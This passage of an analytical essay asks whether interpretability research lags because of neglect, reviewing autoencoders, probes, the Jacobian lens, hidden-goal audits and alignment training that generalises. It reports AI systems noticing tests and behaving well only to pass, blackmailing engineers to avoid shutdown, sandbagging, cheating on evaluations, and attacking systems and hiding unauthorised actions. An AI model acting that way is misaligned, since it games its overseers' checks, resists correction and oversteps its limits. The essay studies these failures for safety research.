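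Researchers also have to find out how features work together. When Claude 3 Sonnet read "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", the two features that contributed most to predicting "sad" as the next word represented wanting to be alone and sadness. To measure such effects exactly, the team switched off one feature at a time and ran the model again. For a 1,000-token document and an 80-layer model with 300 active features per token at each layer, this takes 24 million runs. By the same arithmetic as before, that is about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, so analyzing fewer than 2,000 documents would use as much compute as training the 70-billion-parameter model. A quick approximation takes far less compute and agreed fairly well with the exact method in Anthropic's examples (a correlation of 0.8).

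Researchers can't yet interpret some interactions within a model, however much they spend. Models move information between words with a mechanism called attention, and Templeton and colleagues expect attention to have its own superposition, which autoencoders on the residual stream don't untangle. They also worry that overlapping features leave meaningless connections in the weights, and that researchers would have to tell these apart from the real ones.

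Much of this is engineering rather than science. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes how shuffling 100 terabytes of activations came to take days, until the team wrote a better program. The team needed another system to find example passages for millions of features. The company expected engineering to be one of the main bottlenecks. Its interpretability team had 18 people at the time.

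Interpretability work also carries over poorly between autoencoder training runs and between models. Barez and colleagues list instability among the known problems of autoencoders, because two training runs on the same model that differ only in their random starting point can produce different features. A label from one run may therefore have no counterpart in the other. When a developer trains a new model from scratch, researchers have to collect new activations, train new autoencoders and check the labels again. Google DeepMind did this for Gemma 3 a little over a year after Gemma 2, though its *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team had by then made fundamental research on such tools a lower priority.

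## Is interpretability behind because little has been spent on it?

Low spending is probably part of the reason interpretability is behind. The field is small and young, and its researchers have far better access to artificial networks than neuroscientists have to brains. But the fast progress of a few researchers doesn't show how quickly a much larger field would advance. The closest comparisons from biology suggest that funding helps most once a field has a reliable method and a way to check its results.

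### Pope's comparison with brains

In *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* (2021), Quintin Pope wrote that the field had put "roughly zero effort" into building leading models to be interpretable. A few groups were already studying finished models, and Pope found their results impressive for so little work. One group had located human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a game-playing program. Another had found neurons linked to facts such as "Paris is the capital of France" and could make the model act as if the capital were London.

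Pope's main argument is a thought experiment in which aliens give researchers AI systems, some as clever as a rat and some as clever as a person. The researchers can't copy, pause or rerun the systems. They have only 1960s technology and can insert at most ten electrodes into each system. Every electrode is much larger than the circuits it measures, and every insertion might break something. Judging by the progress made on artificial networks, one would expect these researchers to learn almost nothing.

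Neuroscientists worked under roughly these conditions and still learned something. In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that stimulating certain regions of a rat's brain with a current rewarded the rat and changed its behaviour, and Robert Heath showed similar results in humans in 1963. Later researchers reversibly disabled learned fear in mice and relieved some cases of treatment-resistant depression by stimulating selected neurons. Brains didn't evolve to be easy to interpret, so Pope concluded that engineers who design networks to be interpretable should be able to do better.

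Pope offers four explanations for neuroscience's lead, and only one is about neglect. It is that people had put more total effort into understanding brains and were less inclined to give up. The others are that larger networks may be easier to interpret, that brains may be easier to interpret than artificial networks of the same size, and that the brain results may be less impressive than they look. If brains have a clearer structure, more money for studying today's models won't close the gap, though money for designing different models might.

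Pope proposed retraining models with different designs and measuring how easily researchers could suppress a chosen fact in each. One design choice Pope had in mind was dropout, a training technique that switches off neurons at random. If dropout switches off 10% of neurons, a concept stored in a single neuron is unavailable 10% of the time. The network has to store the concept in three neurons to keep it available 99.9% of the time.

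There is evidence against the idea that larger networks would be easier to interpret. Amodei writes that superposition was a much worse problem in language models than in the earlier vision models, and OpenAI's autoencoder team found that larger language models needed more features for the same accuracy.

### Objections to the comparison

One reader objected that brains contain a lot of redundancy because they have to survive knocks and parasites, and that this is why an electrode in roughly the right area has an effect. Training instead pushes a network towards compression. The reader compared the result to the shortest program that does a given job, which would be hard for anyone to explain or change.

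Pope replied that the noise added during training disrupts a network far more often than knocks disrupt a brain, and that resistance to parasites should make brains harder to control from outside. Training also changes every part of a network constantly, so the parts can only develop together if each can use the others' signals. Later work gives both sides some support. Superposition is a kind of compression, but autoencoders have found millions of features that can be roughly named, which would be surprising if the compression were as thorough as in the shortest program.

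People also make unusually helpful research subjects. A researcher can calibrate a lie detector by asking someone in a brain scanner to tell a few truths and a few lies. Another reader wondered whether an AI system could give similar feedback. Pope guessed that getting a model to lie reliably would be orders of magnitude harder than asking a person, but that collecting many examples afterwards would be orders of magnitude easier. Even then, a lie told on request may look different inside the model from one told to avoid being caught.

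A more basic objection was that people may be unable to understand some of a model's concepts. The reader who raised it expected researchers to keep finding useful clues, such as a sign that a model is thinking about blueberries, but thought a complete explanation might be beyond them, just as most people can't follow what the physicist Ed Witten thinks about string theory. Pope saw clues and complete explanations as points on a spectrum, and suggested that people might learn alien concepts by having a model's activations fed into their nervous systems. That suggestion is too speculative to rely on much. Whether people can understand all of a model's concepts is also a separate question from whether the field has been neglected.

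The comparison also conflates influencing a brain with understanding it. Heath could change how a person felt without knowing what the stimulated neurons computed. One reader warned that a brain region that almost matches a concept like "reward" would be disastrous to rely on for safety. Pope answered that the example was only meant to show how much room there is for improvement. It does show that, but it is much better evidence for the pragmatic programme than for the ambitious one.

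Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) has a stronger version of the comparison. Olah writes that countless brilliant people have only started to understand the brain after decades of work. He is more hopeful about artificial networks because they are easier to study. Researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, without noise. They know the strength of every connection and can change any of them. They can also study exactly the same network as their colleagues, whereas every brain is different and neuroscientists soon lose access to the neurons they have measured. These advantages should make each hour of work more productive, but they don't show how many hours the problem needs.

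### Amodei's race against capabilities

In April 2025, Amodei argued that interpretability work was urgent. He described a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He wrote that researchers could now identify millions of concepts inside a network and trace its reasoning, which they couldn't do a year earlier. Anthropic was "doubling down" to reach its goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

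Amodei bet that it would take five to ten years, which points to 2030 to 2035, so that goal shouldn't be read as a forecast. To get there by the end of 2027, the field would have to move about two to four times as fast as he expected. If yearly progress rises with effort to the power 0.5, this would take roughly 4 to 14 times the effort. If the exponent is 0.1, it would take more than 500 times the effort even for the five-year estimate. Whether Amodei's remedy can work in time therefore depends on this exponent, which nobody has measured for interpretability.

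He wanted more people to join from universities and other sciences, especially neuroscience, and he thought the latest results had opened many directions to pursue in parallel. That is a good reason to expect more researchers to help, at least at first. He also mentioned reports that a major machine learning conference had rejected a popular workshop on mechanistic interpretability on what looked like a pretext. If those reports are right, some of the neglect comes from academic culture, and money alone may not fix it.

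Amodei also argued that export controls on chips could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use part of it to let interpretability catch up. The extra time would help even if extra researchers added little, as long as the field kept advancing at its existing pace.

### Gao and Goodfire on what more work could do

By late 2025 some researchers had given up on understanding models fully and turned to more pragmatic work. In *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's study of autoencoders, argues against abandoning that aim. Gao compares testing a model's behaviour to debugging a program by having it print messages, which give a little information at a time and can mislead. Gao likens understanding the model to using a proper debugger, which shows the programmer all at once which assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects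 future AI to look very different from current models, and thinks that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares circuits, the parts of a network that carry out one behaviour. In 2022 researchers explained a simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 channels, and it still left out a large part of the model. Gao's team at OpenAI later explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and used a somewhat stricter test of whether the rest of the network mattered.

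Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the newer circuits come from small models that the team trained from scratch to be easier to interpret. Training models this way is close to what Pope had proposed. The method can't scale to frontier models, and the team's next target is an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. Gao hopes that patterns found there would help with GPT-2 and so on, but admits that full understanding "might not even be possible".

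According to the post, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures of understanding that Gao's team can think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Gao considers this healthy, since the field is nowhere near running out of things to improve. But it makes the effect of spending especially hard to judge, because scores that have never risen above zero don't show whether more effort would raise them. Researchers also gain little from meeting a stricter standard, because the resulting paper looks no more impressive than earlier ones. Gao thinks the field has to fix this by valuing rigour more.

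Eric Ho, chief executive of Goodfire, argues most directly that interpretability is behind because it has been neglected. He guesses that the world has fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers, which is close to the 122 in the September 2025 tally. He points out that computer vision, language processing and generative modelling all went from academic curiosities to world-changing technologies within a few years once people scaled them up. He expects the same of interpretability, partly because language models can take over the tedious work of sorting and labelling. Goodfire sells interpretability and would benefit from the "radically more investment" Ho calls for, which is a reason to trust his optimism somewhat less. He concedes that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people can ultimately explain.

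Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor who works on interpretability, makes a similar point in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He is wary of dismissing any field because neural networks and reinforcement learning were both unfashionable before they transformed AI. That is a good reason not to dismiss interpretability, but it gives little reason to expect success, because the examples include only fields that succeeded. In the fields Ho names, computers could also score results automatically, for example by checking whether a program had labelled a picture correctly.

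Goodfire has since proposed a target of this kind. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes using interpretability tools during training to choose what a model learns from each example. If the training text solves maths problems in the voice of a pirate, a developer could have the model learn the maths without the voice. The tools succeed if they make training produce the desired result, which is much easier to score than understanding, and customers might pay for it.

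However, it measures control, which researchers can have without a full explanation, as the brain experiments showed. It could also make safety checks less reliable. Amodei warns developers against training on the output of interpretability tools, because those tools should serve as an independent test of the finished model. Goodfire suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing, and says the problem still needs work.

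### Would fast progress stay fast?

Recent progress is only weak evidence about what a much larger effort would achieve. A field that starts from almost nothing can improve a lot in a year, and researchers usually try the easiest problems first. The number of researchers, their computing power and the quality of the models that help with the work also increased over the same period. Estimating the return to effort would require separating these influences, which nobody seems to have done.

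Progress has also depended on particular ideas. Amodei recalls that superposition blocked the field for a while, until several groups found that sparse autoencoders, an existing technique from signal processing, could separate the overlapping concepts. Spending ten times as much on studying single neurons would hardly have helped, though ten times as many people trying different approaches might well have found the technique sooner. This history supports some optimism about doubling or tripling the field, particularly if the newcomers try different approaches, but it provides very little evidence about a thousandfold increase.

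### What money did for the human genome

The Human Genome Project is probably the best-known case of heavy funding producing the promised result. It ran from 1990 to 2003, cost roughly $3 billion, and read most of the three billion letters of human DNA. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* credits genome sequencing with revolutionising molecular biology.

Funding worked well for the Human Genome Project because the hardest scientific step had already been done. Chemists had been able to read short stretches of DNA since the 1970s. Laboratories could divide the genome among themselves, check each other's sequences, and measure how much was left. Even so, about 8% of the genome was too repetitive for the methods of the time, and researchers didn't finish sequencing that part until 2022, with newer technology.

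Some interpretability work is of this kind. Training autoencoders for every layer of a model is expensive and easy to divide, and a larger budget would produce more of them. But when two autoencoders find different features in the same model, researchers have no agreed way to tell which is right, whereas two laboratories that read the same DNA should get the same letters. Even with the genome in hand, biologists still had to find out what the genes do. Interpretability researchers have had every weight of the models they study from the start, and they likewise have to find out what the weights do.

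### What a complete map did for the worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm one millimetre long, shows how far understanding can lag behind data. The hermaphrodite has 302 neurons. According to *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015), Sydney Brenner's group in Cambridge spent 15 years tracing its wiring through electron microscope images, largely by hand with coloured pens. The map, published in 1986, included about 5,000 chemical connections between neurons, 600 electrical ones and 2,000 connections to muscles. A later check found a single tracing error.

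The map explained some behaviours quite well. Researchers used it to identify which neurons probably drive the worm forwards and which drive it backwards, then confirmed this by killing those neurons with a laser. They also worked out how the worm moves away from a light touch. But the neurons around the throat, which control most other behaviour, have so many connections that a signal can get from almost any one to any other in a few steps, and no clear circuits stood out there.

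Nearly four decades later, Emmons (2024) reported in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* that the functions of many neurons were still unknown. Sar, Patton and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* that it is still unresolved exactly how the worm's wiring, neural activity and behaviour are related.

This seems to be only partial evidence against the argument from neglect. More than 1,000 laboratories now study the worm, but many of them work on other parts of its biology, and neuroscientists at first showed little interest in the map. The map also couldn't show whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron, or capture wireless signalling, in which neurons release chemicals that travel through the body. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis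 elegans*, measured signals between 23,433 pairs of neurons and found that they differed from predictions based on anatomy, partly because of wireless signalling.

AI researchers don't have these gaps in their data, so neural networks may not take as long to understand as the worm. But the worm shows that most of the work can remain even after the wiring diagram is complete. Much of that work wasn't possible until researchers had new tools, such as proteins that light up when a neuron is active.

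Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested standard neuroscience methods on a system with no missing data, a simulation of the chip from an early Atari games console. They could observe and change all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* or *Pitfall*. When they disabled the transistors one at a time, they found 186 that were each necessary for only one of the games. Each of these transistors does some simple operation, such as part of an addition, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the chip has *Donkey Kong* transistors. Other methods identified the chip's clock signal but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

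Jonas and Kording's methods were therefore not enough to understand a fairly simple machine, even with perfect access to it. The study doesn't show that better methods would fail, and interpretability researchers have some that Jonas and Kording didn't try. Engineers understand this chip completely because people designed it. Jonas and Kording think better theory would have been the most obvious help. If they had known that processors contain circuits for adding numbers, they could have looked for those circuits.

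## What has the effort so far produced?

Interpretability researchers can now find some problems that ordinary tests miss, and companies use their methods to investigate models that misbehave. Researchers still can't explain how any frontier model works as a whole, and two of the leading teams, at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, no longer have that as their main aim. Alignment researchers have found a few kinds of training whose effects carry over to new situations, but much alignment training works only in situations like those it covers.

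### Autoencoders against simpler probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged mainly by how accurately they could rebuild a model's activations from a few features. The team then tried them on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025 in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, which also outlines the experiment's design.

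The team compared two kinds of probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. To make one, researchers record the activations for many harmful and harmless prompts, then look for a weighted sum that separates the two groups. A dense probe uses all the numbers in the activations, while the team's sparse probes used only a few autoencoder features. The most important test used jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) that weren't in the training examples.

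The team thought the sparse probes might work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A dense probe can pick up accidental patterns, such as a phrase that happens to occur mostly in the harmful examples. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to do this, provided the autoencoder has found the right features.

The dense probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe that used a single feature couldn't fit its own training examples. A sparse probe with about 20 features fit them and did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Dense probes also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the autoencoder had probably lost some of the relevant information.

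*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found much the same on a wider range of tasks. It tested probes with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and data that differed from the training examples. In all four settings, autoencoder probes did worse on average than logistic regression, a standard way to fit a dense probe. Simple methods also did about as well as autoencoders at spotting accidental correlations and poor-quality data, where autoencoders had at first looked useful. Two members of the DeepMind team were co-authors, so this isn't a fully independent confirmation.

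Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the DeepMind experiment showed about autoencoders. He argued that the experiment also assumed that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few concepts people understand. If that assumption is false, even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly might not produce better probes. Another reader suggested that the model's concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the researchers'. An autoencoder that found the model's version could help people predict what the model will do, but would still score worse in a comparison that used the researchers' labels.

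Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that a narrow loss would have been acceptable but this gap was large. The team's decision to give autoencoders a lower priority was also based on failures in other applications, such as making a model forget something, and on defects in the features themselves. For example, some concepts had no feature, and some features stayed inactive where a more specific one activated instead.

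Marks drew a conclusion that is worse for the field. The success of dense probes suggests that people need interpretability of any kind less than they thought, because a dense probe used only as a classifier explains nothing about the model. This seems right for tasks where researchers can collect good labelled examples, as they could for harmful prompts. Marks expects interpretability to be more valuable where they can't. In one of his experiments, a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies had learned to rely on gender. Researchers removed the gender-related features without any examples that separated gender from profession. But deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, so the task was easier than it had looked.

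Goodfire objects that most such evaluations use clean labels and test data close to the training data, so they may underestimate how well autoencoders work in real use. This objection applies less to DeepMind's test, which deliberately used jailbreaks unlike the training data.

### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025 the DeepMind team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and was working on specific safety problems instead. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives disappointment with ambitious work, both the team's own and others', as one reason. Autoencoders still left a significant error that showed no sign of going away. When a researcher disables part of a network, the rest often compensates, which makes it hard to tell what that part did. There was also no sign that models trained to be interpretable would become efficient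 enough to use at the frontier.

Models had also begun to recognise tests, exploit loopholes in their training and show hints of scheming, so researchers could study behaviour that earlier models hadn't exhibited. Most existing interpretability methods struggled with this behaviour because it occurs in large models that reason at length, use tools and respond to complicated surroundings.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses a case from Anthropic to argue for this approach. In Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. But the model had also become much better at noticing that it was being tested, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activations associated with being tested and subtracted it while the model worked, the rate rose to about 8%.

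The best version of this pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did not beat it, despite the field's extensive work on them. The researchers also had only a very incomplete understanding of the model. However, subtracting the pattern only partly suppressed the awareness, and changing a model's activations can have side effects. The 8% is therefore better evidence that the 0% was misleading than that the true rate is 8%.

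The team now measures its progress with proxy tasks, problems on today's models that stand in for a later safety problem. One is to stop a current model from behaving differently when it recognises a test. Its researchers are meant to try the simplest methods first, including just asking the model or reading its written reasoning. They can still explore out of curiosity, but the team aims to stop after about two weeks and look for a task that checks the result. The team says it would have learned more about autoencoders, and sooner, if it had worked this way in 2024.

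Critics reply that this approach gives up on understanding. Looking inside a model takes extra work, and under the new rules the results have to compete with those of methods that skip this work. A study that discovers how a model computes something may then lose to one that improves a score without explaining anything. If managers use the scores to decide which projects continue, research into understanding could gradually disappear without anyone choosing to end it. Leo Gao's case for the ambitious programme rests on a similar worry, that people who don't know why a safety method works won't notice when it is about to fail.

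The DeepMind team answers that a task can test understanding directly, for instance by asking researchers to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving. This is a good answer for claims that lead to predictions researchers can check soon, but it helps less with work that might take ten years to produce results, and the team says it wants results within about that time. The team also claims that one more researcher would probably achieve more on practical problems, but this doesn't rule out the ambitious programme eventually succeeding with much more time and investment.

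### Searching for a planted goal

Researchers can test understanding more strictly by hiding something in a model and asking other people to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal: doing whatever it predicted its training would reward, even where this made its answers worse. They then gave the model to four teams that didn't know the goal. The three teams that could inspect the model's internals and training data found the goal. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and didn't find it.

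This is one of the clearest successes for a group that used interpretability, but the comparison doesn't show how much interpretability itself helped. The successful teams used autoencoders, hostile prompts and searches of the training data. Marks later noted that semantic search, which finds text by its meaning and doesn't involve the model's internals, was a good alternative to the autoencoder on this task. A fairer comparison would have included a team with the training data but no access to the internals. With only four teams, one team's good or bad luck could also have changed the result a good deal.

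Another such contest had a less encouraging result. One group trained some models to do badly on purpose (known as sandbagging), and a second group tried to tell them from models that were simply weak. The second group could not do this consistently with either behavioural tests or simple methods for reading the models' internals. A planted goal or habit may also be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training, because the people who plant it know that it exists and roughly how large it is.

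### Internal evidence in real investigations

By 2026 companies were using interpretability techniques on their own products. Developers usually release a model with a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities and the safety tests it went through. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview covered enough interpretability techniques that a published list of them was based on it. That list inspired a guide for general readers, Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*.

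Investigators also use these methods after something has gone wrong. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Anthropic's interpretability team has helped investigate such incidents, including one during cyber testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. Investigators often want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which a log of its actions may not show. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists several of the resulting reports, including one from October 2026 on unintended actions during evaluations and during the company's own use of Claude.

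Some interpretability tools have helped developers fix faults in their models. In May 2026 Anthropic published natural language autoencoders, in which a language model writes an English description of another model's activations. Bleeding Edge AI's *Anthropic Read Claude's Mind to Fix a Production Bug* (2026) reports that the company used them to catch a version of Claude cheating on an evaluation, and to diagnose a fault in the language of Claude's answers, which it then fixed in Claude Opus 4.6. The developers acknowledge a serious weakness in the method. The model writing the description may add plausible thoughts that the activations don't contain, and nobody can trace which part of the activations led to which part of the description.

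OpenAI still uses sparse autoencoders for this kind of work. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes earlier research into why some models misbehave broadly after further training on a narrow set of bad examples. The researchers compared the model before and after this training and picked out the features whose activity had changed most. They didn't need to know in advance what they were looking for, whereas a probe would have required labelled examples of it. DeepMind's team also considers sparse autoencoders powerful for discovery, even though the autoencoders did badly as classifiers.

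It is hard to say how much this adds. The companies choose which cases to publish, and they are less likely to write up an investigation that found nothing useful inside the model. Nobody seems to have had a second team investigate the same incidents using only the logs, which would show how often internal evidence changes the diagnosis.

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to convince many people that the model is dangerous. A company might hesitate to withdraw a profitable model if its only evidence were a suspicious pattern of activations. If the argument is right, interpretability is most useful when it leads investigators to behaviour they can show to others, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

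### The Jacobian lens

The most discussed new technique of 2026 is Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which lists words that a model seems to have in mind partway through its computation. Suppose x is the list of activations at some middle layer. Researchers first measure how a tiny change in each of these numbers would change the numbers at the final layer. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian. They average it over a large number of positions in text to get a single table J for the layer, then calculate

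word scores = U · norm(J · x)

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling of its final activations, and U is the table that converts the result into a score for each word. The activations at this layer tend to make the model more likely to output the highest-scoring words, now or later.

Anthropic found a small, changing set of words that were neither copied from the text nor predictions of the next word. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an experiment in which researchers interfered with the representation of "Spanish" while Claude read a Spanish passage. Claude still continued the passage in good Spanish. But when it had to use the passage's language to answer a question, it named Victor Hugo, who wrote in French. The model apparently has one route for writing Spanish and another for reasoning about the text being Spanish, and the lens finds the second.

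This could help with a growing safety problem, because it may reveal reasoning that a model doesn't write down. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, an outside review that Anthropic requested, concludes that the technique has found something significant and improves researchers' ability to make models safer. It is more cautious about Anthropic's comparison with a theory of human consciousness and warns against reading too much into explanations that fit results after the fact.

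The lens also makes mistakes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in the text contribute very noisy measurements, which spoil the average. Their improved version sorts the activations into clusters, calculates a separate table for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each table. In practice it mostly discards the bad clusters. In their tests, the new lens found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, and it is just as simple to use.

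An attempt to reproduce the original lens's advantage on two small GPT-2 models from 2019 failed. The logit lens, an older technique that leaves out J and applies the final step directly to the middle layer, did better at 33 of the 34 layers tested. This doesn't refute the results on Claude, because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and may do little of the silent reasoning that the original lens is meant to find. But it suggests that a technique's performance can depend on the model as much as on the technique.

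### Anthropic changes its priorities

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of direction much like DeepMind's. The Anthropic team's main focus had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has moved substantially towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

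One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The team therefore wants monitors that read activations directly. The incidents of 2026 have also increased the demand for investigations. In addition, the company wants to better predict how training will shape a model's behaviour.

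The remaining long-term work is basic science about how models think and how they generalise from training, some of it at a higher level than individual features and connections. Anthropic was also still publishing detailed reverse-engineering in August 2026. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer model and looked for the useless or harmful connections that overlapping features can leave in the weights. They scored each connection by how much it affected the output and whether the effect helped, hoping that people could eventually remove the useless ones and interpret what is left. Anthropic had suspected that Claude 3.5 Haiku contained such connections but could not point to specific examples in any trained language model.

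The change is consistent with Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, since better monitors serve that goal more directly than a full explanation would. Because Anthropic had about a third of the people in the September 2025 tally of interpretability organisations, the change also means that a count of interpretability researchers now overstates how many are trying to understand models completely.

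Both teams may have moved away from the ambitious programme too early. In October 2026, Goodfire reported that most neurons in large language models have one main function. Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important update, but not a sign that interpretability will soon be solved.

### Alignment training that carries over

Alignment researchers have a clearer measure of success, because they can train a model and count how often it misbehaves. But a low count means little if the model only learned to pass one test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared kinds of training by how well their effects carried over to different situations.

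Kutasov and colleagues started from the finding that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. They think Claude 4 did this largely because its safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. When the model had to act on its own with tools, it fell back on what it had learned in pre-training, which included stories about AI systems that turn against people. Consistent with this explanation, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

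The table gives the rate of misbehaviour for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI explaining its values | about 30 million | 3% |
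| More examples with explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Thousands of examples of good behaviour did surprisingly little, even though they closely resembled the test. Examples in which the AI also gave good reasons worked far better. Even data in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice worked as well as the largest set of explained dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth of the tokens.

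The difference was larger in a separate automated audit, where training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour and the model trained on advice did best. Anthropic had seen the same problem in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had been trained on such dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on them. Training on dilemmas like those in a test can therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

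Documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and behave, also had effects that carried over. Together with stories about AI systems that behave well, they cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of tools to the training chats also helped, even though the model didn't need the tools.

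This training took little compute. K2-Horizon's pre-training used about five million times as many tokens as the advice data contained. The quality of the data mattered more than the quantity, since misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19% when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. But finding the right data took many rounds of experiments, which the token count doesn't include.

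Lindsey is less hopeful overall. Seven months after these results, he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues show that some training carries over, and the failures they report are examples of the poor generalization Lindsey describes. They also worked with older models on fictional dilemmas, while Lindsey was writing after a year of real incidents with newer ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in November 2025, evhub (2025) still described most current models as pretty well aligned and worried mostly about the future.

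AI systems can already do some of this research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten failures that public benchmarks measure, such as deception and complying with jailbreaks. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method and trained the target model for about half an hour on one chip, then tried to improve the score. The best methods greatly reduced the failures while mostly preserving the model's abilities. These methods were also effective on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, did worse.

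This is good evidence that more effort brings results on failures that people can already measure, but much weaker evidence that it does so on failures without a benchmark. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose tasks where an objective score, not a person's judgement, determines whether a fix works.

### Estimating the return on effort

These results can't give a value for *b*, the exponent that links understanding to effort, because the methods, models and goals all changed between 2023 and 2026. Researchers went from explaining the features of a model with 512 neurons to investigating incidents with frontier models.

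Alignment scores have a similar problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. A falling rate of misbehaviour might then mean that models are better aligned or that they are better at recognising tests. The scores are still useful, because OpenAI found that models with better results on one evaluation also tended to behave better in real use. But it is safer to compare models of the same generation than to infer a trend from 2023 to 2026.

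The comparisons within a single task are more informative, and in several of them the choice of method mattered more than the amount of effort. Dense probes, which take almost no compute to train, detected harmful intent better than autoencoders, which take a lot. One pair of prompts was enough to show that Claude Sonnet 4.5's score was misleading. Three million tokens of advice did as much as 85 million tokens of dilemmas. In each case, more effort on the weaker method would have achieved little.

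The disappointing results from autoencoders should lower expectations for putting more effort into them as classifiers and, to a lesser extent, for the ambitious programme that had relied on them. These results can't show what a large effort on other approaches would achieve, because nobody has made one.

Hidden-goal audits could give a direct estimate of *b*, which is now only a guess. Suppose researchers planted different goals in 100 copies of a model and gave separate teams 10 or 40 days to find them. If the teams found 20 goals in 10 days and 40 goals in 40 days, four times the effort would have produced twice the output, and *b* would be 0.5. Repeating the test on the same models with newer tools would separate the effect of better methods from that of more work. The estimate would apply only to planted goals.

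## Does far more machine labour make neurons readable?

Researchers have twice used AI to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL. In 2023, using GPT-4, they counted about 1.7% of the neurons as well explained. In 2026, using much better AI tools, one of the same researchers estimated that about 70% have one main meaning. Comparing the two attempts is the nearest thing interpretability has to a test of what more effort achieves, but it's a poor test because the second attempt also used a looser standard and started from a different idea of what neurons do. AI tools made it practical to try that idea on many neurons, but the idea seems to have come from a person looking at a single neuron.

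### What OpenAI tried in 2023

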